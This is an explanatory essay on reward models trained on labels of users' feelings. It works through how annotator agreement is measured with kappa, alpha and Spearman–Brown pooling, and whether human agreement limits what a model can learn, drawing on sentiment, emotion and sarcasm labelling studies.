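# How far reward models can be trusted when their labels are guesses about what users feel

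## Labels of what users feel, and how agreement on them is measured

A reward model scores an AI system's responses. Developers use the scores to train the system or to choose the best of several candidate answers. Most reward models learn from hired annotators' comparisons of two answers, but several companies and research groups now train them on users' reactions to an AI assistant's answers. Each reaction first needs a mental-state label, which records what the user felt or meant, such as "satisfied", "frustrated" or "sarcastic". Nobody observes the state itself, and people who label the same reaction often disagree. It is an open question how far a reward model trained on such labels should be trusted.

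A programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a failing test, the repair produces a new error, and the programmer replies "great, thanks a lot". A labeller must decide whether this user is satisfied. The new error suggests sarcasm, but some people do thank a tool for trying, and this programmer may not have run the test yet. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of the logs of a coding assistant at Google, gives rules for labelling replies of this sort. Under these rules, "Great!" and "thanks!" are signs of a satisfied user, while a new error caused by the assistant's last suggestion is a sign of an unsatisfied one. Both signs are present here, so two careful labellers could follow the rules and still disagree. Labellers turn to the surrounding conversation only if the reply itself seems ambiguous, and they may choose "Cannot Judge" if they are still unsure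 after about three minutes of reading.

### Where the labels come from

A label supplied by the user is a self-report. In commercial products, self-reports are mostly explicit feedback, meaning ratings that users choose to give, and few users give them. In the Google logs, users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. A thumb or a heart rates the answer, which is not quite the same as reporting a feeling. Researchers can ask about feelings directly. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social-media users mark the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no outsider can check such a report against the emotion.

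An observer label comes from someone other than the user, based on the user's text, voice or behaviour. Two of the three researchers on the Google study acted as human observers. They independently labelled a random sample of 50 turns per category, with the neighbouring turns in view, then settled their differences by discussion.

Human observers are slow and expensive, so much recent work uses an AI judge to label the user's reaction from their next message. Evaluations inferred from what the user says or does next are called implicit feedback. Nam and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times as many as had thumbs ratings. It matched the settled human label in 75% of the sampled cases. Seeing the next message can make detection much more accurate. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022)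 tested this with an earlier generation of chatbots. A classifier that saw only the conversation and the chatbot's reply detected satisfaction with a balanced accuracy (the average over satisfied and unsatisfied cases) of about 75%. With the user's next message, it reached about 95%. Those users had to write a comment whenever they got a bad reply. Among ordinary users, who didn't have to comment, the gain was smaller, from about 65 to 71 on a related measure.

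Actions count as implicit feedback too. For example, a user who copies an answer probably liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two problems with this kind of feedback. Copying gives no definite negatives, since a user who copies nothing may still have been content, and the answers users react to are not a random sample of all answers.

### How a label becomes a reward

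A label can turn into a score for a single response. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, took conversations from WildChat, a large collection of exchanges between people and a chatbot, and had an AI judge sort the follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the cases that remained neutral and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4. Their reward model reads the conversation and the response, without the follow-up, and estimates the probability that the label *y* will be above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

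R = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3),

which is the average label the model expects. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the response earns 2.7. In this scheme "great, thanks a lot" would count as a 4 if the judge took it literally, and probably as a 1 if the judge took it as sarcasm. A misreading of that kind moves the label from one end of the scale to the other.

A label can also turn into a preference between two responses, which is the more usual format. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, picked out messages in which users tried again and gave some feedback. They had a model rewrite its answer in the light of the feedback, and recorded the rewrite as better than the original. They trained the assistant on these pairs directly. A reward model would normally learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives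 the probability that response A beats response B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference counts, so pairs alone never settle whether a reward of 3 is good or bad.

Once trained, the reward model can rank answers that no user has seen. For requests without follow-up, Jin and colleagues had a reward model score 64 candidate answers and used the highest and lowest as a new training pair. Han and colleagues used a reward model that estimated the probability of a Love reaction alongside one that had learned helpfulness from annotators' paired comparisons. They call the reaction a practical proxy and do not claim that it measures true satisfaction.

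The practice has reached products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, converts users' responses into reward signals and releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. The reported results include a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. To calculate that figure, a person or an automated system had to judge which messages expressed dissatisfaction.

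### Measuring agreement

Since nobody can look up the right label, researchers usually assess labels by how often two labellers agree. Percent agreement is the share of items on which their labels match. It makes the labels look more reliable than they are when one label is much more common than the others, as is normal with users' reactions. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, Peng and colleagues found 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two labellers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

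Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that chance would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Suppose two labellers read the same 100 replies and mark the users who seem frustrated. A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they agree on every reply.

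| | B: frustrated | B: not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: frustrated** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **A: not frustrated** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose two labellers each mark the user as frustrated in 20 of 100 replies. Both mark the same 12 replies and neither marks 72, so they agree on 84 and observed agreement is 0.84. By chance, both would mark the same reply 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the time and neither would mark it 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. Despite the 84% overall agreement, when one labeller marks a user as frustrated, the other agrees only 12 times in 20.

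Agreement of 0.50 is "moderate" on a common verbal scale. Computational linguists came to treat roughly 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value, according to *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009). The two observers in the Google study reached 0.72. These cut-offs are conventions. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that not all researchers accept them and that critics find them too rigid for subjective tasks.

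Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. To calculate it, researchers divide the labellers' actual disagreement by the amount that chance would produce, and subtract the result from 1. It works for any number of labellers and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. It also allows for missing labels, so it suits projects in which each labeller sees only part of the data. For the table above, alpha is also 0.50. Alpha and kappa differ when labellers use the labels at different rates, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each labeller's own rates, whereas alpha uses the pooled rates.

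Some labellers give ratings on a continuous scale, such as how annoyed a speaker sounds from moment to moment. Here emotion researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For two sets of ratings *x* and *y*,

CCC = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean *x* − mean *y*)²).

A constant gap between two labellers' ratings lowers the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) but doesn't affect ordinary correlation. If one person rates five clips 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.5.

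### Reliability, validity and two sorts of error

Agreement is evidence of reliability, the share of the variation in labels that would recur if someone repeated the labelling. It is much weaker evidence of validity, which is how closely the labels track the state they are meant to measure.

Suppose ten parents at the finish line time a school 100-metre race with stopwatches. If some press the button slightly early and others slightly late, without tending to repeat one another's mistakes, their errors are independent, and the average of the ten times is usually more accurate than a single time. But if they all start their watches when they hear the starting pistol, they share an error. The sound takes about 0.3 seconds to reach them, so every recorded time is too short. The ten times may agree closely, which makes them reliable, but adding a hundred more parents would not make them valid.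 Artstein and Poesio make the same point with two witnesses to an event, who can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Errors that labellers share about what users feel can change how replies rank, because they affect some replies and not others. An error that shifted every reply's score equally would leave the ranking intact. For example, labellers who take thanks at face value will misread users who are sarcastic or merely polite, and the model will learn to misjudge those users.

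Kappa gives little indication of which errors produced it. The counts in the table give a kappa of 0.50, and they are what one would expect if 50 of the replies were clear to everyone and the labellers guessed on the other 50, each marking one in five as frustrated. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman propose a model like this, with easy items and coin-flips, in which kappa roughly equals the share of easy items. But the same counts would also arise if about 14 of the 100 users were frustrated and each labeller independently misread about 9% of the replies. They could also arise if both labellers missed the same few sarcastic users, whose replies would be among the 72 that neither marked. Extra labellers would correct the scattered misreadings. They would show which replies were hard but would not resolve the 50 guesses, and they would repeat the mistake about the sarcastic users.

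### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who worry about modest agreement on the labels often say that it puts a ceiling on the model, by which they may mean any of three limits.

Agreement between people gives only a rough idea of how well a model can match a labeller. Nobody can predict a labeller's guesses, so no model will match them all. But James cites work that warns against treating human agreement as a hard limit, and a model can match a labeller more often than a second labeller does.

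How well a model can track what the user actually feels is a separate question, which depends on the validity of the labels. Li and colleagues compared observers' majority labels with the writers' own reports of their emotions and found kappas from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. On most emotions, AI judges came closer to the self-reports than human observers did. The task offered 28 labels, many of them similar, such as joy and excitement, so agreement may well be higher when the only choice is between satisfied and dissatisfied. Some of the difficulty would remain, because a sentence like "I love morning classes", an example from Li and colleagues, can express pleasure or annoyance.

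Even a valid label of what a user feels can limit how useful a model is as a reward. Peng and colleagues noticed that users complain when an assistant rightly refuses a sensitive request. These users really are dissatisfied, but a reward model trained on their complaints learns to score proper refusals lower. The researchers corrected about 572 of these labels in a dataset of 186,000, or 0.3%, which is too few to change a kappa score for agreement much. With the correction, their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. However, its accuracy in preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

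Sparse and noisy labels can also be more useful than they seem. Few users leave Love reactions, but when Han and colleagues averaged their model's predictions over 10,000 prompts, the averages correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in Love reactions across ten versions of the assistant. This result doesn't show how well Love reactions track satisfaction.

### Four views of modest agreement

Some hold that a model cannot do better than the agreement among the people who label its training data. Others answer that labellers' errors are largely independent and average out over many labels, so a model can become more accurate than any one labeller. A more pessimistic view is that labellers share the same mistakes, so even when they agree closely, a model may learn how users sound instead of how they feel. Some researchers regard disagreement as information about the reply and its readers,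 and think developers should keep it in the data instead of settling it by majority vote.

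## The view that human agreement sets the limit

Suppose 100 people read the programmer's "great, thanks a lot", and 80 take it as sarcasm while 20 take it as thanks. A model given the same words does best by choosing the majority's answer, which matches a randomly chosen reader 80% of the time. A larger model or more training data would not raise that figure, because nothing in the reply shows which readers will take it as thanks. Two readers picked at random would match each other only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the limit is higher than the agreement rate, as Boguslav and Cohen and later Richie and colleagues have argued. But the limit still falls as agreement falls, and if readers split evenly over a reply, no model can match a randomly chosen reader more than half the time.

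Developers also use labels of this kind both to train a model and to test it. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) therefore took as their main hypothesis, in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, that agreement between labellers "provides an upper bound for the classifier performance". If they are right, a developer can learn from a small, cheap labelling exercise how good a reward model could become.

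### How much observers agree

Mozetič and colleagues had one of the largest collections of human sentiment labels. Their labellers, 83 of whom were native speakers hired for the job, marked 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, judging the writer's attitude. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by two people or by the same person. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts confusing negative with positive four times as heavily as confusing either with neutral.

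Emotion labels make finer distinctions. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) collected labels for 58,000 Reddit comments from a pool of 82 raters, who could choose among 27 emotions and "neutral". Three raters saw each comment without its thread, and two more were added if the first three had no label in common.

Of these datasets, the one in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) is closest to a conversation with an AI assistant. The researchers asked 179 people to bring assigned problems to a customer-service chatbot. Human operators secretly typed the chatbot's replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Three observers then labelled 838 of the customers' messages.

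*Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (Swanson, Lukin and colleagues, 2017) used replies from online political arguments. In one exchange, a user writes "Your attitude is wrong" and another replies "Now there is some persuasive debating." Labellers said whether any part of the reply was sarcastic, without being told what counts as sarcasm.

Two further studies used texts about politics and public policy. In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, five people judged whether tweets supported or opposed public health measures during the pandemic. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 labelling tasks from political science, one of which was to spot emotive rhetoric. The three, all doctoral students, each labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them.

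| Source | What observers judged | Labellers per item | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozetič and colleagues | Sentiment of tweets, eight language sets | 2 | Alpha | 0.12 (Spanish) to 0.61 (English) |
| *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* | Stance of 801 tweets on health measures | 5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 |
| Demszky and colleagues | 27 emotions in Reddit comments | 3 or 5 | Cohen's kappa, two raters drawn at random | 0.10 (grief) to 0.75 (gratitude) |
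| Labat and colleagues | 11 labels in customer-service chats | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | About 0 (admiration) to 0.96 (gratitude) |
| Swanson and colleagues | Sarcasm in 10,003 forum replies | 5 to 7 | Alpha | 0.23 |
| Swanson and colleagues | Sarcasm in 600 selected replies | 25 | Alpha | 0.39 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Emotive rhetoric in 100 political texts | 3 | Alpha | −0.02 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two labellers. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the studies differ in their labels, their labellers and how often each label occurs, but few reach the 0.67 that computational linguists came to treat as the minimum. Agreement on sarcasm is low even compared with other judgements of the same material. When Swanson and colleagues' labellers said whether a forum reply disagreed with the post before it, alpha was 0.68. Alpha describes how well typical labellers match,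 however many there are, so the higher sarcasm figure with 25 labellers doesn't mean that adding people improved agreement. The 600 replies also included 200 that had already looked clear-cut.

The emotion figures may also be somewhat too high, because both teams ran pilot studies and dropped labels on which people agreed poorly. Demszky and colleagues removed boredom, doubt and calmness, among others.

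### Why gratitude is easy and annoyance is hard

Gratitude ranks highest in both emotion datasets. The table below shows kappa for six emotions, along with the F1 score of BERT, a language model that Demszky and colleagues trained on their dataset of Reddit comments in 2020. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

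| Emotion | Kappa, Reddit comments | BERT's F1, Reddit comments | Kappa, customer-service chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Anger | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Joy | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Annoyance | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Disappointment | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Relief | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

People usually express gratitude with a few fixed words. In the Reddit comments, few other words were as strongly tied to any label as "thanks" and "thank" were to gratitude. Observers of the customer-service chats probably relied on the same words, but the customers reported feeling gratitude far less often than observers labeled it. Annoyance and disappointment are less strongly tied to particular words, and an observer often has to infer from the situation that the writer expected something better.

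This is a problem for training reward models, because a user whose coding assistant has just broken a test is more likely to feel annoyed or disappointed than furious, and observers agree least about annoyance and disappointment. Some of the disagreement is harmless, however, since "annoyed" and "disappointed" both describe an unhappy user. When Labat and colleagues' observers rated how positive or negative each message was on a five-point scale, alpha was 0.58. For a reward model that only has to place users on a scale from dissatisfied to satisfied, that figure is a better guide than the 0.32 for annoyance.

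The table also helps explain why so many researchers believed in the ceiling. BERT detected the emotions that people agreed on well. Across all 27 emotions, the correlation between Demszky and colleagues' kappas and BERT's F1 scores is about 0.90, so a developer who knew only the kappas could have predicted fairly accurately where the model would perform poorly.

But a correlation this strong could arise without a ceiling. The word "thanks" makes gratitude easy for both people and models to recognize, so both would score well on it even if neither limited the other. Rare emotions also add to the correlation. Grief, the rarest label, had the lowest agreement, and BERT had so few examples to learn from that it scored 0. Annoyance, however, was common and still had low agreement and a low BERT score, so low agreement does seem to go with comments that are hard to read, not only with scarce ones.

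Later models have also improved on BERT without any change in the labels. BERT's average F1 was 0.46, while models trained for *Emo Pillars* (2025) and then tuned on the same Reddit comments reached 0.54 and 0.55. Disagreement among the 82 raters was therefore not the only thing that limited BERT in 2020.

### Classifiers that approached the line, and some that crossed it

Mozetič and colleagues tested the ceiling more directly. They trained support vector machines, a common type of classifier at the time, and scored them with the same alpha they had used for people. They added the tweets 10,000 at a time to see when the scores stopped improving.

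On the English tweets, the classifier's alpha rose from 0.42 to 0.52 as its training data grew to the full set of about 90,000. It was still improving at that point, but remained below the labellers' 0.61. On the Polish tweets, it peaked at 0.54 after 150,000 tweets, just below the labellers' 0.57, and adding the remaining 40,000 or so did not help. The Slovenian classifier levelled off at 0.46, against 0.49 for the labellers. These results suggest that once a model comes close to human agreement, buying more labels of the same kind may be a waste of money.

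The classifier scored higher than the labellers' agreement, the supposed limit, on three other datasets: German tweets (0.43 against 0.34), a combined set of Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian tweets (0.47 against 0.33) and, narrowly, tweets about American shares (0.48 against 0.44). Mozetič and colleagues argue that when alpha is below about 0.4, agreement is a poor guide to how hard the task is, and researchers should look for faults in the labelling instead.

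They did find faults in the labelling. The figure of 0.33 for the combined set came entirely from Serbian tweets. One person had labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets, and had done so consistently. A classifier trained on the Croatian tweets alone reached 0.59, since it had only one person's habits to learn. Two people had labelled over 90% of the German tweets, and one of them was much more consistent than the other.

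The explanation is convincing for these datasets, but it considerably weakens the hypothesis. If agreement below 0.4 is a poor guide to how well a model can do, then it can't be used to set a ceiling for sarcasm (0.23) or annoyance (0.32), which are the labels that make people worry about a ceiling.

For German, the gap between the classifier's agreement with the labels and the labellers' agreement with each other also widened by the end of the year. *A Simple Approach to Multilingual Polarity Classification in Twitter* (2016) described a classifier that matched the German labels 66.8% of the time, up from 61.0%, using 89% of the data. Two German labellers had given the same tweet the same label only 49.7% of the time.

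In every dataset, labellers who unknowingly saw a tweet again matched their own earlier answers better than the classifier matched the labels. This self-agreement was 0.67 for the German tweets and 0.82 for the tweets about shares. It is a more plausible limit than agreement between labellers on how well a model can predict one particular person, because it reflects only that person's inconsistency. Self-agreement was usually much higher than agreement between labellers, so much of what looks like noise in these datasets comes from people who consistently apply different standards.

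### Where current models stand

When *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) surveyed sentiment analysis, models had already come close to perfect scores on the simplest form of the task, telling positive from negative film reviews. The two best-known test sets, IMDB and SST-2, leave out neutral texts, which removes many of the cases people disagree about.

General-purpose language models then caught up with people on less tidy texts. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could replicate human analysis of sentiment, though they still wanted human experts to judge how intense an emotion was.

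In 2026, Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same written instructions as the three doctoral students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also agreed less with people on the texts that people disagreed about. On the first seven tasks, they matched a student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

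Models have become much more capable since 2016, yet their scores on these tasks still cluster around the human figure and fall when it falls. Someone who believes in the ceiling can cite this as evidence, but the scoring method explains it more simply. The researchers scored each model by its agreement with individual students, and a student's mistakes and personal leanings lower that score however well the model reads the text.

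Human agreement can also change. In one task, the students judged whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions, with rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose to 0.64 when the students labelled the same 100 texts again. Most of the recent models also improved, but two of the smallest did worse with the longer instructions. The students had written the new rules themselves, which may have helped them. Even so, the limit cannot be a fixed property of the texts, because it more than doubled after the instructions were rewritten.

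Higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels, either. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that mechanical rules are easy to repeat but tend to miss the concept the researcher wanted to measure.

### What the test labels can no longer show

The view that human agreement sets the limit is most defensible as a claim about what test scores can show. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) asked how high a score researchers should believe when the labels are uncertain. Foley argues that if a classifier does better than a realistic simulation of a human labeller, nobody can tell from the score whether the classifier is really better or has learned the noise in the dataset.

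Foley worked with 343 web pages that people had rated on a four-step scale from "clearly non-controversial" to "very controversial". To imitate a labeller, Foley picked one of each page's ratings at random and treated it as a prediction, so the predictions varied only on pages where people had disagreed. Foley repeated this 10,000 times and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen controversial page ranks above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one.

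The imitation labeller's median AUC was 0.89 when the average of each page's ratings was treated as the truth, and 0.85 when one randomly drawn rating was used instead. The first published classifier for these pages had scored 0.743 and the best one 0.856. Foley concluded that the improvement from the first to the best was believable, but that researchers should distrust any further gains on this dataset until someone collected more labels.

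The result depends a lot on how one simulates a labeller. The 0.89 is inflated because the rating used as the prediction is also part of the average used as the truth. A cruder simulation, which changed labels at random based on the overall agreement rate of 64%, had a median AUC of only 0.64. By that standard, even the first classifier was better than a person. But the overall agreement rate is a poor basis for the simulation, because using it assumes that every page is equally doubtful.

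Label errors can hide a real difference between models. Suppose a test set has 200 replies, half of them from satisfied users, and 30 of the labels (15%) are wrong at random. Two observers who independently made errors at this rate would have a kappa of about 0.49. Model A classifies 184 of the 200 users correctly, and model B classifies 194.

| | Score with perfect labels | Average score with 15% of labels wrong |
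|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 79.4% |
| Model B | 97% | 82.9% |
| A model that reads every user correctly | 100% | 85% |

The faulty labels shrink the gap between A and B from 5 points to 3.5 and make it harder to distinguish from luck. Only the replies on which the models differ can show which is better. If there are 14 of these, B is right on 12 and A is right on 2, then with perfect labels, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. With the faulty labels, the expected split is about 10.5 to 3.5. Two equally good models would produce a split of 10 to 4, or a more uneven one, about 18% of the time, so a careful developer would not yet conclude that B is better.

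With 2,000 replies instead of 200 and the same error rate, the expected split would be 105 to 35, which would leave little doubt. Foley therefore recommends collecting more data at the existing level of agreement and does not insist on better labellers.

Adding more replies to the test would not solve the problem with scores above 85%. Suppose a third model, C, matches 180 of the 200 labels, for a score of 90%. Only 170 of the labels are correct, so C must have repeated at least 10 of the mistakes. If the mistakes are random, C matched them by chance and will probably do worse on new replies. But if the labellers share an error, C can learn it, and would then keep scoring higher than B on larger tests while judging users' feelings less accurately.

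Modest human agreement doesn't limit what a model can learn. B is right about 97% of users whether or not the test shows it, and it would be the better reward model of the two. But modest agreement does limit the developer's ability to recognise B and to notice when training has begun to favour models like C.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model disagrees with a person, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. Comparing the two labels cannot show which is the case. This mattered less when models made obvious mistakes that any careful reader would have caught, but current models have made it a practical problem for many labelling tasks.

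One way to go beyond human agreement is to stop treating any labeller as the standard. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* treats the true stance of each tweet about health measures as unknown, and estimates from the pattern of answers how often each person and each model is wrong. It estimates that a large language model found 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, while most of the five people found between 54% and 61%. But the model correctly classified only 84% of the remaining tweets as not opposed, compared with at least 94% for every person. A single agreement score would have combined these two results. False alarms would matter a great deal in a reward model, because each time it wrongly labels a user unhappy, it counts that against an answer that may have been good.

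Estimates of this kind usually treat labellers' errors as independent. If all five people had made the same mistake, the method would tend to count it as correct and give a lower score to a model that avoided it.

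## The view that random error averages out

If labellers make their mistakes independently, a model trained on their labels can agree with the labellers more than they agree with each other.

### Why the limit is a square root

Suppose half of all users are satisfied and half are dissatisfied, and two labellers each read a user correctly with probability *a*, whichever kind of user it is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their observed agreement is

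P_o = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Each labeller uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula for kappa gives

kappa = (*a*² + (1 − *a*)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2*a* − 1)².

A model that correctly identifies what every user feels agrees with a labeller whenever the labeller is right, which happens with probability *a*. Its kappa with that labeller is (*a* − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2*a* − 1, which is the square root of the labellers' kappa with each other. If the labellers' kappa is 0.50, each of them is right about 85% of the time, and the perfect model scores 0.71. The model scores higher than a second labeller would because it adds no mistakes of its own.

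A model can agree with each labeller more than the labellers agree with each other if it is more accurate than a single labeller and its mistakes are independent of theirs. If the model is right with probability *m* and each labeller is right with probability *a*, the model's kappa with each labeller is (2*m* − 1)(2*a* − 1). This is higher than the labellers' kappa with each other, (2*a* − 1)², whenever *m* is greater than *a*. A model that is right 92% of the time would have a kappa of 0.59 with each of these two labellers.

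The relation is only approximate when one label is rarer than the other. In the earlier example of 100 replies with a kappa of 0.50, one possible explanation was that about 14 users were frustrated and each labeller misread about 9% of replies at random. A perfect model would then have a kappa of about 0.69 with either labeller.

A more serious complication is that some replies are harder to read than others. Suppose half the replies are clear to everyone and labellers flip a coin on the rest. The kappa between two labellers is again 0.50, but no model can predict a coin flip, so a model's best possible kappa with a labeller is also 0.50, no better than another labeller's. When labellers agree at 0.50, the best a model can do therefore ranges from 0.71, if their mistakes are spread evenly, down to 0.50, if the mistakes are concentrated on replies that nobody can read.

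### Pooling labels

The square root is a special case of a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*).

A perfect model has a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, so its observed correlation with the labels is the square root of their reliability. Alpha was 0.58 when Labat and colleagues' observers rated how positive customers' messages were, so even a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.76 with one observer's ratings. Researchers also use the formula in reverse. If a model's scores correlate at 0.60 with labels whose reliability is 0.50, the scores would correlate at about 0.85 with labels free of random error.

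A second formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average over *k* labellers when a single labeller's reliability is ρ:

pooled reliability = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

| Labellers per reply | Pooled reliability if one labeller's is 0.40 | Perfect model's correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
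| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Averaging makes the low agreement on sarcasm less of a problem. Swanson and colleagues' 25 labellers had an alpha of only 0.39, but their average verdict would have a reliability of about 0.94, so another 25 people of the same sort would give almost the same averages. Those averages could still be wrong, because both formulas count anything that labellers have in common as signal, including a shared error.

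Developers rarely pay even five people to read the same reply, so most of the averaging happens during training, across similar replies. Suppose 200 dissatisfied users paste the same error message back into the chat, and labellers misread 15% of them at random. The model gets about 170 "dissatisfied" labels and 30 "satisfied" ones. If nothing distinguishes the 30 conversations from the rest, the model does best to treat all 200 users as dissatisfied, which is correct even for the 30 who were mislabelled.

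The model's predictions will be underconfident, giving such users an 85% chance of being dissatisfied instead of 100%. This does little harm in a reward model, because random errors at a constant rate shrink every difference between answers by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. With 15% of labels wrong, an answer that satisfies 90% of users gets a "satisfied" label 78% of the time, and an answer that satisfies 50% of users still gets one 50% of the time. A developer who knows the error rate can also undo the shrinkage.

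### Models that beat their labellers

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the source of the belief that a system can't score higher than its labellers' agreement. They and a professional search service found prominent researchers who asserted it, but none who cited any evidence. The service also looked for counterexamples and narrowed about 100 papers to six, which described 20 systems that scored higher than their labellers' agreement. The tasks ranged from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies in court testimony. Across these systems, median agreement was 0.75 and median performance was 0.84.

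The service was looking for winners, so the number 20 doesn't show how common they are. The comparisons are also less reliable than they seem, because nearly all of them compare a system's F1 score with the labellers' agreement, and Boguslav and Cohen explain that F1 and kappa are equivalent only if chance agreement is close to zero. That is roughly true when labellers pick phrases out of a long text, but not when they sort testimony into true and false, where guessing gives a kappa of 0 and an F1 of about 0.5.

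Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by simulating the labellers and scoring people and models with the same measure. In their first simulation, each item was a number, and labellers were more likely to say yes to higher numbers. Two simulated labellers each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a logistic regression model learned from all the labels. On 100 new items, the labellers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model fell short of 0.40, the square root of 0.16, mainly because the items differed in difficulty and labellers were almost equally likely to say yes or no to many of them.

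Both simulated labellers followed the same rule, so they could equally be one person who labels the training items once and the test items twice. A person's agreement with their own earlier answers is therefore not a strict ceiling either, because the model always gives the person's more likely answer, while the person sometimes gives the other one.

The second simulation was more realistic. It varied how consistent the labellers were and how far apart they set their thresholds for saying yes. In some settings, the labellers also used a second variable that was hidden from the model, and in some the model's own answers were noisy. In 46 of the 54 combinations, the model agreed with the labellers more than they agreed with each other. Different thresholds helped the model, because it settled on a compromise that was closer to each labeller than they were to each other. The eight exceptions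 all involved the hidden variable, and in seven of them the model's answers were also noisy. In the eighth, the labellers were very consistent, shared a threshold and relied heavily on the hidden variable.

Reward models are often designed to use less information than the labellers have. Labellers judge the user's reaction from the follow-up message, but a reward model like Peng and colleagues' reads only the conversation and the answer. The same answer will please one user and annoy another, so even a model that has learned everything the answer can reveal may match the labels less often than two labellers match each other. Low agreement of this kind is not evidence that the labels were too noisy to learn from.

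In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) deliberately corrupted the training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose correct labels are known. A small neural network trained on the correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. When each training label had a 50% chance of being replaced by one of the nine wrong digits, its error rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%.

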